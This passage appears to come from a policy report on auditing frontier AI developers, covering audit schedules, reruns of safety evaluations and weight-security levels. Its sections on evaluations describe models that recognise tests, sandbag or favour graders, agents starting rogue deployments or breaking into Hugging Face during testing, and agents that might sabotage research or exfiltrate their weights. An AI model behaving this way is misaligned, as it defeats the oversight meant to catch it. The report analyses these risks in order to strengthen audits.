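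Meanwhile, the department has to rely mostly on contractors' own reports. One contractor, Logzone, gave itself a nearly perfect score that a government audit found was far too high, and it paid roughly $500,000 to settle the resulting allegations. In November 2026, two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that included inaccurate assessments and missing security plans. The alleged failures went back to 2018, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). These settlements show that a false score can go unpunished for years, though two cases are too few to establish how common false scores are.

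Many contractors carried on anyway. In a Redspin survey, 78 percent of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it from an outside assessor, and 22 percent had delayed or slowed down (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Redspin sells these assessments, so its respondents may be keener on them than other contractors.

If a schedule starts with self-assessment and adds stricter checks over time, independent checks come last, when opponents have had the most time to organise against them. An AI regulator could instead start by letting developers assess themselves against most criteria while outsiders check a random few. Developers would then have a reason to score themselves honestly, and the regulator would learn how long each outside check takes before scheduling the rest.

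### Design before operation

Accountants and certifiers usually begin with the design of a control, because they can test it before the company has records of the control in use. A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers design on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers operation over a period, usually between three and twelve months. Many companies buy a Type 1 report first for customers who don't want to wait for a Type 2.

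SOC 2 does not require a company to go on to a Type 2 report, or to renew either type. Customers commonly want a report less than about a year old. When the next one is late, the company may send them a "bridge letter" in which its managers state that nothing important has changed, but the auditor does not vouch for this letter.

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, links the audit steps more closely. In stage 1 the certifier reviews documents and readiness, and in stage 2 it checks whether the company works as the documents describe. The certificate lasts three years. The certifier returns for a smaller surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year between full assessments, and repeats the full assessment before the certificate expires. The cycle also allows the standard to change. Companies had until October 31, 2025 to move from the 2013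 edition to the 2022 one.

Under both schemes, the company has a lot of influence over what the audit covers. A developer could hold a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for its customer-facing product even if the audit did not cover its training clusters. Readers have to check the scope statement to find this out, and many probably look only at the certificate.

The sequence suits the first Illinois audits because developers will have few records under the new framework duty in early 2028. The length of the operating period is harder to adopt. An auditor may have thousands of access requests to sample from six months at an ordinary company, but a developer with three major releases a year makes only one or two release decisions in that time. For rare events, a criterion should specify how many the auditor must examine, even if that means going back two years.

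### A yearly core and a rotating remainder

Rotation means that auditors test some criteria every year and the others in turn. The US government uses it in FedRAMP, its programme for approving cloud services. Under FedRAMP's traditional process, an outside assessor tests every applicable control before approval. Each year after that, the assessor tests a fixed core and a share of the rest, so that the tests cover every control within three years. The assessor also retests controls that have changed.

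Suppose a baseline for AI developers has 90 criteria. Auditors test 30 of them every year and spread the other 60 over three years, testing 20 each year. They then test 50 criteria a year, or 150 over three years, which is 44 percent fewer than the 270 tests they would run if they tested everything annually.

Rotation saves tests, but a rotated control that breaks the day after its test can stay broken for almost three years. If the controls for the 60 rotated criteria each fail at a rate of 10 percent a year, only an audit reveals a failure, and the developer then fixes it at once, an average of about eight would be broken at any time. Testing all 60 every year would reduce that to about three but require 40 more tests a year. Whether the extra tests are worthwhile depends on which controls they cover, so criteria whose failure could be catastrophic belong in the core.

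Some supporting criteria belong there too. If nobody checks that the access logs are complete until the third year, the auditor may then find nothing to sample.

FedRAMP 20x, which the programme began piloting in 2025, relies much less on rotation. Cloud companies show that they meet a set of "key security indicators", using software that reads the live configuration of their systems as far as possible. The 2025 pilot rules required them to repeat automated checks at least weekly and manual ones at least every three months. An automated check could therefore find a faulty password setting within days.

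Software can confirm that a release needs two electronic approvals, but not that either approver read the safety evaluation. The audited company also runs most of the software, so an assessor has to examine whether the checks measure what they are supposed to. The 20x approach looks promising for checking a developer's storage permissions and logging, but auditors will still have to read documents and question people to assess the developer's judgement about whether a model is safe to release.

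### Return when something changes

A release, a material change or an incident triggers an event-triggered audit, regardless of the schedule. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, combines triggers with fixed dates. Companies subject to its full requirements must run penetration tests at least once a year and after any significant change to their infrastructure or applications. The last new requirements in the standard's current version became mandatory on March 31, 2025.

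The weak point is that the company usually decides whether its own change was significant. If it wrongly decides that a change was not, no test takes place and no deadline is missed, so nobody outside notices. The next auditor can partly make up for this by picking out the large changes in the change log and checking that a test followed each one.

Triggers can also bunch together. If five AI developers each had four triggering events a year at random times, the average would be fewer than two a month, but about one month a year would have four or more. Real releases probably bunch together more than that, because companies respond to each other. A programme that depends on triggers therefore needs to keep some auditors unscheduled.

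### Different frequencies for different subjects

Brundage and colleagues would combine periodic, triggered and automated checks according to how fast each subject changes. In their proposal for internal audit at AI developers, Gomez and colleagues list four frequencies to choose from. The examples and drawbacks in this table are illustrative:

| Frequency | Possible use at an AI developer | Main drawback |
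|---|---|---|
| Annual | Whether the safety team can really stop a release | A change in January may go unexamined until December |
| Twice a year or quarterly | Access rights, logging, incident records | The same security staff have to answer questions again and again |
| Ad hoc or rapid review | A new model or a replaced safeguard | The auditor may cover only what fits into a few days |
| Continuous | Storage permissions, model versions in use | It reaches only what software can measure |

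Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that more frequent audits keep conclusions relevant but slow down the development and safety teams, and they conclude that developers need different audit frequencies for different subjects. They also distinguish how often auditors test from how often the audit plan is revised. A developer can fix the plan for a year, update it periodically or revise it continuously as risks change. Under the risk-based approach they describe, audits are planned according to current risks rather than by rotating through departments.

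Rotation is still useful alongside risk-based planning. A plan based only on risk can leave out a subject for years because everybody believes it is safe, and that belief may need testing.

### How long a conclusion stands

A simple model makes "rate of change" more precise. Let material changes arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. The probability that none has arrived after *t* years, so that the audit conclusion still stands, is

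**P = exp(−rt)**

The chance that the conclusion still holds falls to 80 percent after 0.223 ÷ *r* years, which is the value of *t* when P is 0.8.

| Material changes a year | 80% chance of still standing | 50% chance | Chance after a full year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 163 days | 506 days | 61% |
| 1 | 81 days | 253 days | 37% |
| 4 | 20 days | 63 days | 2% |

A yearly audit therefore looks tolerable for a governance process that changes materially every other year, but an audit's conclusion about a model that changes four times a year would almost certainly be out of date before the next audit.

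The model assumes that the conclusion was initially right, that changes are independent, and that their average rate is known and constant. It also assumes that a single material change invalidates the conclusion and that nothing else can. Each of these assumptions can be wrong. A conclusion about an AI model's safeguards may become wrong without any change at the company, for example if outsiders discover a new way around them.

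Developers also plan their releases, so auditors can make their conclusions last considerably longer by asking for the release calendar and finishing just after a release. If a developer releases a model every 91 days and the auditor finishes the day after a release, no new release can affect the conclusion for about 90 days. If the auditor finishes at an arbitrary point between releases, the chance that the conclusion still stands after 60 days is 34 percent, compared with 52 percent under the model that treats releases as random.

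Triggered checks look very efficient in this model. With four changes a year, a fixed schedule alone would need about 18 checks a year to keep an 80 percent chance, while checking after each change takes four. Fixed checks are still needed because developers will not report every change. If they reported 90 percent, unreported changes would occur at a rate of 0.4 a year, and a fixed check roughly every 204 days would maintain the same 80 percent chance for those changes.

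Equal confidence in every conclusion would be a wasteful goal, though, since some wrong conclusions matter far more than others. Brundage and colleagues want timing to reflect risk as well, and a standard calculation from maintenance planning suggests how. Suppose each audit costs *c*, faults appear at a rate of *λ* a year, and each fault does harm worth *h* a year until an audit finds it. With audits every *T* years, a fault lasts *T*/2 on average, so the yearly cost is *c*/*T* + *λhT*/2. The cheapest interval is

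**T = √(2c ÷ λh)**

If an audit costs $100,000, faults appear once every two years and each does $10 million of harm a year, the best interval between audits is 0.2 years, or 73 days. If faults appear eight times as often, the best interval is about 26 days, just over a third as long. A control whose failure does 100 times as much harm is worth checking ten times as often, even if it rarely changes. The formula works only when faults are rare compared with audits, and the harm figure will usually be a guess. Still, it gives a reason to check weight storage more often than its slow rate of change would suggest.

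### Expiry and downgrading

Most audit reports are dated, but readers have to judge for themselves whether they still apply. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and the conditions under which it remains valid. A finding would automatically become invalid when an important assumption no longer holds.

An audit conclusion about a chatbot's biology safeguards might list the model version, the safety classifier and the tools the model can use. It could expire when any of these changes, or after 90 days at the latest. The developer's release system could notify the auditor of each change, and a public register could show the conclusion as "not current". An auditor could restore it after rerunning a few tests.

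CMMC already uses a simple multi-year schedule. A Level 2 self-assessment is valid for three years but lapses if the company misses its yearly affirmation, according to the Department of War. The affirmation is only the company's word, so this rule does not catch contractors that sign falsely. A company that passes with some permitted gaps must close them within 180 days.

The conditions should attach to each conclusion separately. If an overall verdict rests on ten conclusions, and a different material change undermines each of them once every two years, the verdict faces five changes a year. Under the exponential model, the chance that the verdict still stands would fall to 80 percent after 16 days. For each conclusion, it would take 163 days.

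Automatic expiry could also discourage repairs. A developer with a clean conclusion might put off fixing its classifier because any change would end that status. One remedy is to agree in advance on changes that leave the conclusion in place, such as a stricter filter that passes a fixed set of tests. Another is to lower the conclusion from reasonable to limited assurance for a few weeks before withdrawing it. Urgent fixes would then have little effect on the developer's status, as long as it let the auditor back in soon afterwards.

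### What counts as a material change

Triggers and expiry both depend on what counts as a material change, and AI developers and regulators have not agreed on a definition. Illinois requires new disclosures for a "substantially modified" model but leaves each developer to describe in its framework how it decides when a modification requires them, so two companies could make the same change and only one of them would report it.

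A threshold based on computing power is clear, but it can miss changes that make a model more dangerous. Under the indicative threshold in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Connecting a model to a laboratory's ordering system takes almost no computing power, but it could increase the danger more than months of further training.

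FedRAMP's recent rules require a cloud company to give notice before a "transformative" change and to report an "adaptive" one afterwards. The company need not report routine maintenance. AI developers could use similar categories, with a list of changes that always count as transformative, such as new weights, a new tool that acts outside the company, or the removal of a safeguard.

Lists will miss some changes, so the developer could also rerun a short set of safety evaluations after any change and call the auditor if a result moves by more than an agreed amount. The developer should compare results with those of the version the auditor examined. If each version is compared only with the one before, several small changes can add up to a large one without any of them exceeding the agreed amount.

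### Known dates and surprise visits

Staff who know that an auditor is coming in April may approve every request properly in March and go back to shortcuts in May. Kirsten Davies, the defence department's chief information officer, wants CMMC to depend less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

An operating test that samples the whole year makes much last-minute preparation for an audit ineffective, because nobody can approve last July's requests now without falsifying the log. But the test only works if there are records to sample. If the developer keeps no history of its storage permissions, an administrator can tighten them the night before the auditors visit and loosen them the day after.

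Surprise visits catch that, but they are disruptive and still need preparation. The engineer who understands the storage system may be on holiday when the auditors arrive. An unannounced attempt to steal a dummy file could lead the security team to shut down real systems or call the police, so at least one senior person at the company should know about any simulated attack in advance. Outsiders also need passes, accounts and confidentiality agreements before they can look at anything sensitive, and the developer has to arrange these before a surprise visit can happen.

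Auditors can instead keep the date fixed and not disclose which criteria they will test. If they test the 60 rotated criteria in a published order, the developer knows which 40 it can neglect this year. Keeping the order secret helps at first, but by the third year the developer can work out which 20 are left. Choosing 20 at random every year avoids this, but about 18 of the 60 would then go three years without a test.

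A mixture of new and repeated tests works better. Each year the auditors could test 15 criteria they have not yet tested and 5 drawn at random from those they have. All 20 would be new in the first year, and the full cycle would take four years instead of three. A developer that had just passed a test would know that the auditors might repeat it the following year.

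## Auditing safety evaluations

Suppose a developer reports that its new model completed 36 of 200 hacking tasks, or 18 percent, and that its frontier AI framework requires stronger safeguards at 20 percent or above. An auditor checking this safety evaluation has to determine how reliable the 18 percent figure is and whether the people who approved the release applied the threshold.

The table gives a baseline criterion for each of six checks. Like the three for model weights, these criteria are only illustrations.

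| Check | Criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right risks | Before testing, the developer lists every risk named in the law, in its framework or in incident reports from the past year. It tests each one or records why it did not. | The dated list, and a list that the auditor wrote before seeing it |
| Same model and settings | The tested model has the same fingerprint, tools, instructions and filters as the model in use. After any difference, the developer reruns the affected tests. | Fingerprints, configuration files and release logs |
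| Enough effort | Testers give the model the tools and number of attempts that a capable misuser could supply. They stop when another round of work raises the score by less than an agreed amount. | The test plan, and the score and hours for each round |
| Reproducible results | When the auditor reruns the results closest to a threshold, the new scores fall within a margin that both sides fixed beforehand. | Prompts, scoring rules, raw outputs and access to the same model version |
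| Nothing left out | Every test run that started appears in the evaluation report, or in an annex with the reason for excluding it. | Computing logs, compared with the report and its drafts |
| Decision follows threshold | Nobody releases a model until its results and safeguards meet the threshold in force on that day. | Dated results, the framework version, minutes and the time of release |

### Where a reported score can mislead

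An auditor can't tell from a developer's documents alone whether the developer tested the right risks, because the documents won't mention a risk that nobody thought of. A risk that the developer did think of may still have no threshold. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) applied two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", to three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It placed other risks, including models that undermine safeguards or copy themselves without permission, in research categories for which OpenAI was still developing evaluations. One condition for tracking a risk was that OpenAI could measure it. That condition is understandable in a testing programme, but it could leave a serious risk without a threshold because nobody knew how to test for it.

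A developer can also choose an unsuitable test for the right risk. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives some examples. Questions about pathogens may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and a hacking exercise may reward skill at puzzles. A test can also be so easy that it gives no useful warning, or so hard that a dangerous model fails it. A reviewer can find these faults by reading the test design, but needs to rerun the test to find a mistake in the scoring software.

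The model "in use" should include any version employees use, since a developer may run a model internally for months before releasing it. The model's settings matter as much as its weights. If the model had no internet access during the hacking test but customers get a version with a browser, the 18 percent score is for a weaker system than the one they use.

Effort is harder to audit because testers can always try one more thing. METR (2024) gave two reasons for testers to actively draw out a model's abilities. Users of a widely available model will try many approaches, some of them better than the tester's. An outside evaluator may also worry that somebody has adjusted the model to fail the test's tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability, and varied prompts and tools make this harder. The number of attempts alone can change a result. If a model succeeds at a task once in 20 tries,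 a test with one try will usually record a failure, but someone who tries 50 times has about a 92 percent chance of at least one success.

Reruns rarely give the same score, because models answer differently from one run to the next. If the auditor repeats the 200 hacking tasks and the model completes 46, the score rises from 18 to 23 percent and crosses the threshold. If the attempts are independent, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five, even if nothing was wrong with the first test. With 600 attempts in each run, the same gap would appear by chance only about 3 percent of the time. Both sides therefore need to agree on the margin and the number of attempts before the rerun, so that neither can choose the interpretation it prefers afterwards.

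An auditor can choose which of the developer's evaluations to repeat. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors usually choose those with results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. They may find errors in the original software, a biased scoring method or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in wording. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, auditors repeat the company's evaluations only from AAL-2 upwards. Repeating an evaluation requires a nearly identical model version and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which outsiders often struggle to get. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose enough for others to judge the quality and limits of a test and, where feasible, to replicate it. A developer that recorded this information from the start would make the auditor's rerun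 much easier.

A developer can hide a dangerous result by reporting only some of its evaluation runs, even if every reported number is accurate. Suppose the danger threshold is a 20 percent success rate and the model's true rate is 22 percent. One run of 200 tasks has about a 22 percent chance of scoring below the threshold. If the developer makes five runs and reports only the lowest score, that chance rises to roughly 70 percent. The auditor should therefore start from the computing logs, which include unreported runs.

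### When a model recognises the test

An evaluation can meet all six criteria and still wrongly pass a model that can tell it is being tested. Such a model may behave well only during the test, or may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills (sandbagging).

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, have jointly shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They also found that models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. Such a model could pass a safety test because it has learned what graders reward, and behave differently when it expects no grader.

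A pass is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model would misbehave in one real task out of 100, and testers give it 500 tasks. If it treats them all as real, the chance that the testers see no misbehaviour is less than 1 percent, so a clean result is strong evidence. If it recognises 90 percent of the tasks as tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 50 can reveal misbehaviour, and the chance of a clean result rises to about 61 percent. A failure is still strong evidence of a problem, because a model that misbehaves even when it suspects a test is at least as worrying as one that misbehaves without suspecting anything.

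Auditors can ask the developer to report how often the model mentioned being tested in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If it did so in 200 of the 500 tasks, those 200 results are weak evidence of how it normally behaves. The other 300 may include tasks where the model recognised the test without writing that down. A better check is to compare test results with records of the model's real work inside the company, where it has less reason to suspect a test, though rare failures may not appear in those records either.

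### How far developers have let assessors in

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment. Assessors may confirm the developer's own work by rerunning tests, reviewing methods or checking whether the conclusions follow from the results. They may test the robustness of a safety claim with their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. They may also supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum describes its members' practice and does not set a standard. It recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, and its members decide when to bring assessors in and how deeply they look. Limiting information is sensible for protecting secrets, but an auditor will have trouble finding what the developer left out if the developer decides what information is necessary.

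AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard for evaluators, covers the conditions under which they work. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will use it to document its working conditions at OpenAI, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This will let readers see the conditions the assessors worked under, but it doesn't ensure that those conditions are good.

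The broadest outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in earlier engagements. METR studied the companies' most capable internal models (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge, but it did not think they could make these highly robust.

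OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors on November 16, 2026, a further step into on-site work. Depending on the task, the assessors may see training checkpoints (saved versions of an unfinished model), source code, evaluation data and monitoring systems, and talk to researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

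| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may interview and can withhold material |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed only provisionally | One training run in the first phase; a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
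| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | Six weeks; a handful of models; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

In the Forum's terms, Transluce mostly confirms OpenAI's work, METR and Apollo test its robustness, and Goodfire mainly provides expertise. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work.

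The publication terms are better than the access terms in some respects. According to Apollo's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may explain publicly which questions it could not assess, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI can still have evidence removed as confidential. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved and declined, and will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will not see Transluce's results on internal-only models, which outsiders have the fewest other ways to check.

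In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that nobody can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to interview further employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the main complaint is that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

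The scope was in dispute within weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Whoever is right, the contract should specify basic terms, such as the number of models covered, before the assessment begins.

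The first phase concentrates on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, which are important and poorly understood. The tasks announced for the four assessors do not include checking whether a past release followed OpenAI's stated thresholds, or rerunning the biology or hacking evaluations on which those thresholds depend, so an annual auditor could not rely on the first phase for these checks.

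### Records first, then reruns, then independent tests

A first audit of safety evaluations should begin with the thresholds and the records of release decisions. The auditor can examine every major release of the year, probably within days for each. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm before a model that reached the "High" level could be deployed. The auditor would check when the evaluation result arrived, which safeguards existed then, who judged them sufficient, and when the release began. The developer broke its own rule, even if the test was good, if it approved the release before the result arrived.

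Delayed releases are also worth examining. According to the advocacy site Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its questions had held up other releases. The public has few details about when or why these delays happened. An auditor could find out whether each one ended because of new evidence or because of a deadline.

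The auditor reruns tests next, using the decision records to choose which results are worth reproducing. If three managers approved a release based on the 18 percent hacking score, the auditor should rerun that test before a biology test on which the model scored far below its threshold. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security similarly advises evaluators with limited time, access and expertise to first determine which results matter for a decision.

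Independent tests of internal models come third, mainly because they require the most skill and the longest preparation. The developer has to provide secure computers, approve the testers and agree on what they may publish. About nine weeks passed between Altman's promise and OpenAI's announcement, and Transluce's work was to start only in early December. An auditor can negotiate this access during the first two steps.

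METR's work with Anthropic has followed a roughly similar order. METR lists a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025 and an attack exercise against the company's internal monitoring of its agents in March 2026. This suggests the order is practical, but nobody has compared it with another.

### The case for independent tests first

Records show only what the company looked for. A developer could test biology, hacking and self-improvement carefully, report every run and comply with every threshold, yet never ask whether its internal agents might work together to get around their restrictions. The first two steps of the audit would still find no problems.

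Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that developers use internally, and many depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place it runs. METR's finding about rogue deployments also supports the objection, since an auditor who only compared test results with thresholds would probably have missed it.

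Independent testers can also miss things. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Testers who don't know what the developer has already tried may also spend their limited time repeating it.

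The objection is right about what an audit must include, and sometimes about timing. Suppose two auditors have ten weeks each, and need 2 auditor-weeks to review the records, 6 for reruns and 12 for independent tests. If they work together on each task in the proposed order, the independent tests start in week five. That delay probably matters little for a chatbot that has been on sale for a year. It could be too long for an internal model that can run experiments and change code without approval. In that case, one auditor should start independent tests on the first day while the other handles the records and reruns.

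The order matters most if money or access runs out halfway. If an audit stops after the records and reruns, an Illinois official can still learn whether the developer followed its framework on evaluations and releases, which is what the law is concerned with. An audit that starts with independent tests and stops there may find a more dangerous problem, but it can't settle whether the developer complied. A compliance audit should therefore prioritize the records and reruns. But if the developer's internal models have wide permissions and no outsider has tested them in the past year, the contract should reserve some time for independent tests at the outset, and the testers should choose their own targets before they read the company's results.

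## Auditing security controls

A safety evaluation does little to prevent harm if someone can steal the model and run it without its safeguards. Security auditors therefore have to examine everything that would help a thief or saboteur: model weights, training systems, unreleased methods, test environments and the permissions of AI agents.

### What developers have to protect

Weights are the most obvious target. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that weights combine all of a model's expensive ingredients in one file. Google reportedly spent nearly $200 million on training Gemini Ultra, but someone who stole its weights would need only enough computing power to run it. The file's size helps defenders, because copying terabytes of data takes time and leaves traces.

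Training systems are vulnerable to tampering as well as theft. Someone who alters the training data or code could hide a flaw in the model.

Unreleased methods are much smaller than weights and harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a useful training technique can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief with the computers and engineers to use a stolen method can improve every model they train afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model.

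Test environments are the computers on which developers try out models, sometimes with safeguards switched off. They have to contain the model as well as keep intruders out. The need for containment was clear in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation.

AI agents that write code or run experiments need accounts and permissions, much as employees do. An internal coding assistant with broad access might accidentally reveal restricted research to an employee who is not allowed to see it. An agent might also try to sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company, so its permissions matter much as a disloyal employee's would.

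### RAND's five security levels

RAND proposed five security levels (SLs) for model weights, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; access controls and logs |
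| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; monitoring of all copies; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | Software that makes weights hard to copy while staff use them; approval of sensitive access by several people; two independent layers of security |
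| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for all weights not in production use; eight independent layers |

Security levels such as SL4 describe the strength of the defences, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how thoroughly an auditor checked. An auditor could do a shallow AAL-1 check on a developer that claims SL4.

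RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 attack methods, most of which attackers have already used. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Nobody has tested the levels by measuring how often attackers of each kind succeed.

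The experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. Suppose a chatbot service sends out one million tokens (word fragments) a second, at about four bytes each. A thief who took over the whole channel could send out a two-terabyte model in about six days. A thief who used only 1 percent of it, to avoid notice, would need about 19 months. A limit therefore helps a lot only if someone is also watching for unusual traffic. It doesn't protect a short description of a training method, which a thief could send out in a fraction of a second.

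A strong defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a weak defence against another. Suppose a thief has five independent routes to a model's weights, each with a 10 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 41 percent. Closing one route lowers that only to 34 percent, while halving the chance of success on all five lowers it to 23 percent. An audit that examines only one route, however thoroughly, can therefore miss most of the risk.

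RAND considered only theft, copying and imitation of weights, so a developer could reach SL3 and still be vulnerable to tampering. RAND also says the levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so auditors have to turn the measures into criteria before they can report that a developer has met a level.

SL3 is probably the right starting point for frontier developers' baseline, because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a system at SL2.

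### Revisions since 2024, and where developers stand

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a separate set of five levels for unreleased methods. A developer that thinks attackers are more likely to go after its weights could reasonably aim for SL4 for the weights and only level 2 for its methods. The new levels rely mainly on compartmentalisation, which means few people know any complete method and each team sees only what it needs. The highest levels would restrict travel, remote work and ordinary conversation, and some measures might require government help.

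The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose working groups include security staff from frontier developers, published a first draft standard for the highest level in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would put research on a network with no outside connection. It would keep the weights in even more isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data could leave. Staff would have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted drives. The draft also covers tampering and disruption, which the original levels left out.

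The draft describes a distinct kind of insider threat, AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves, but it does not yet contain measures specific to them. It also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by RAND's lead author, Nevo, later proposed a national effort to reach it. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. If auditors tested every developer against SL5 in 2028, all of them would probably fail.

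There is little evidence on which security levels developers have reached. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, estimated that most frontier developers were near the end of SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). She noted that developers do not publish this information. Her estimate is more than a year old and came from conversations with the companies, not from audits.

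### What ordinary security audits cover

Developers that undergo SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 audits will already have evidence on many basic controls, such as how staff gain and lose accounts and how the company reviews its suppliers. RAND's two lowest levels consist mostly of such measures. The higher levels also build on government standards. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which the US defence department uses for CMMC Level 2, and SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP's "High" standards for cloud services.

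| Existing check | What an AI auditor may be able to reuse | What it often leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Samples showing that staff followed access and change controls over several months | Research systems outside the agreed scope |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company's risk assessment, supplier reviews and records of corrected faults | An outside view of how hard the weights should be to steal |
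| Penetration test | The routes that testers tried and the faults they found | Routes outside the contract, often including insiders, physical access and AI agents |

An auditor can reuse evidence from an earlier audit if it covers the right systems and the right period, and if repeating a few of the tests gives the same results. Suppose a SOC 2 auditor checked whether 40 departing employees lost their accounts on time, and only two of them had access to the training computers. Even if all 40 accounts were closed on time, the check provides very little evidence about the training computers.

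Brundage and colleagues use the term "boundary mismatch" for the underlying problem, in which the developer guards its public product well but leaves the research systems behind it exposed. Customers ask for audits of the public service they buy, so the mismatch can persist through years of clean audit reports. A thief who reaches the weights through a research server bypasses the audited protections.

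RAND lists five settings in which model weights need protection: training, research, internal use, the public-facing service, and computers run by another organisation. An auditor can compare that list with the scope statement of each existing report. If the reports cover only the public-facing service, the auditor still has four settings to examine.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST is writing overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. According to its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, NIST began the project with a concept paper in August 2025 and plans to cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project got its current name in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial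 Intelligence".

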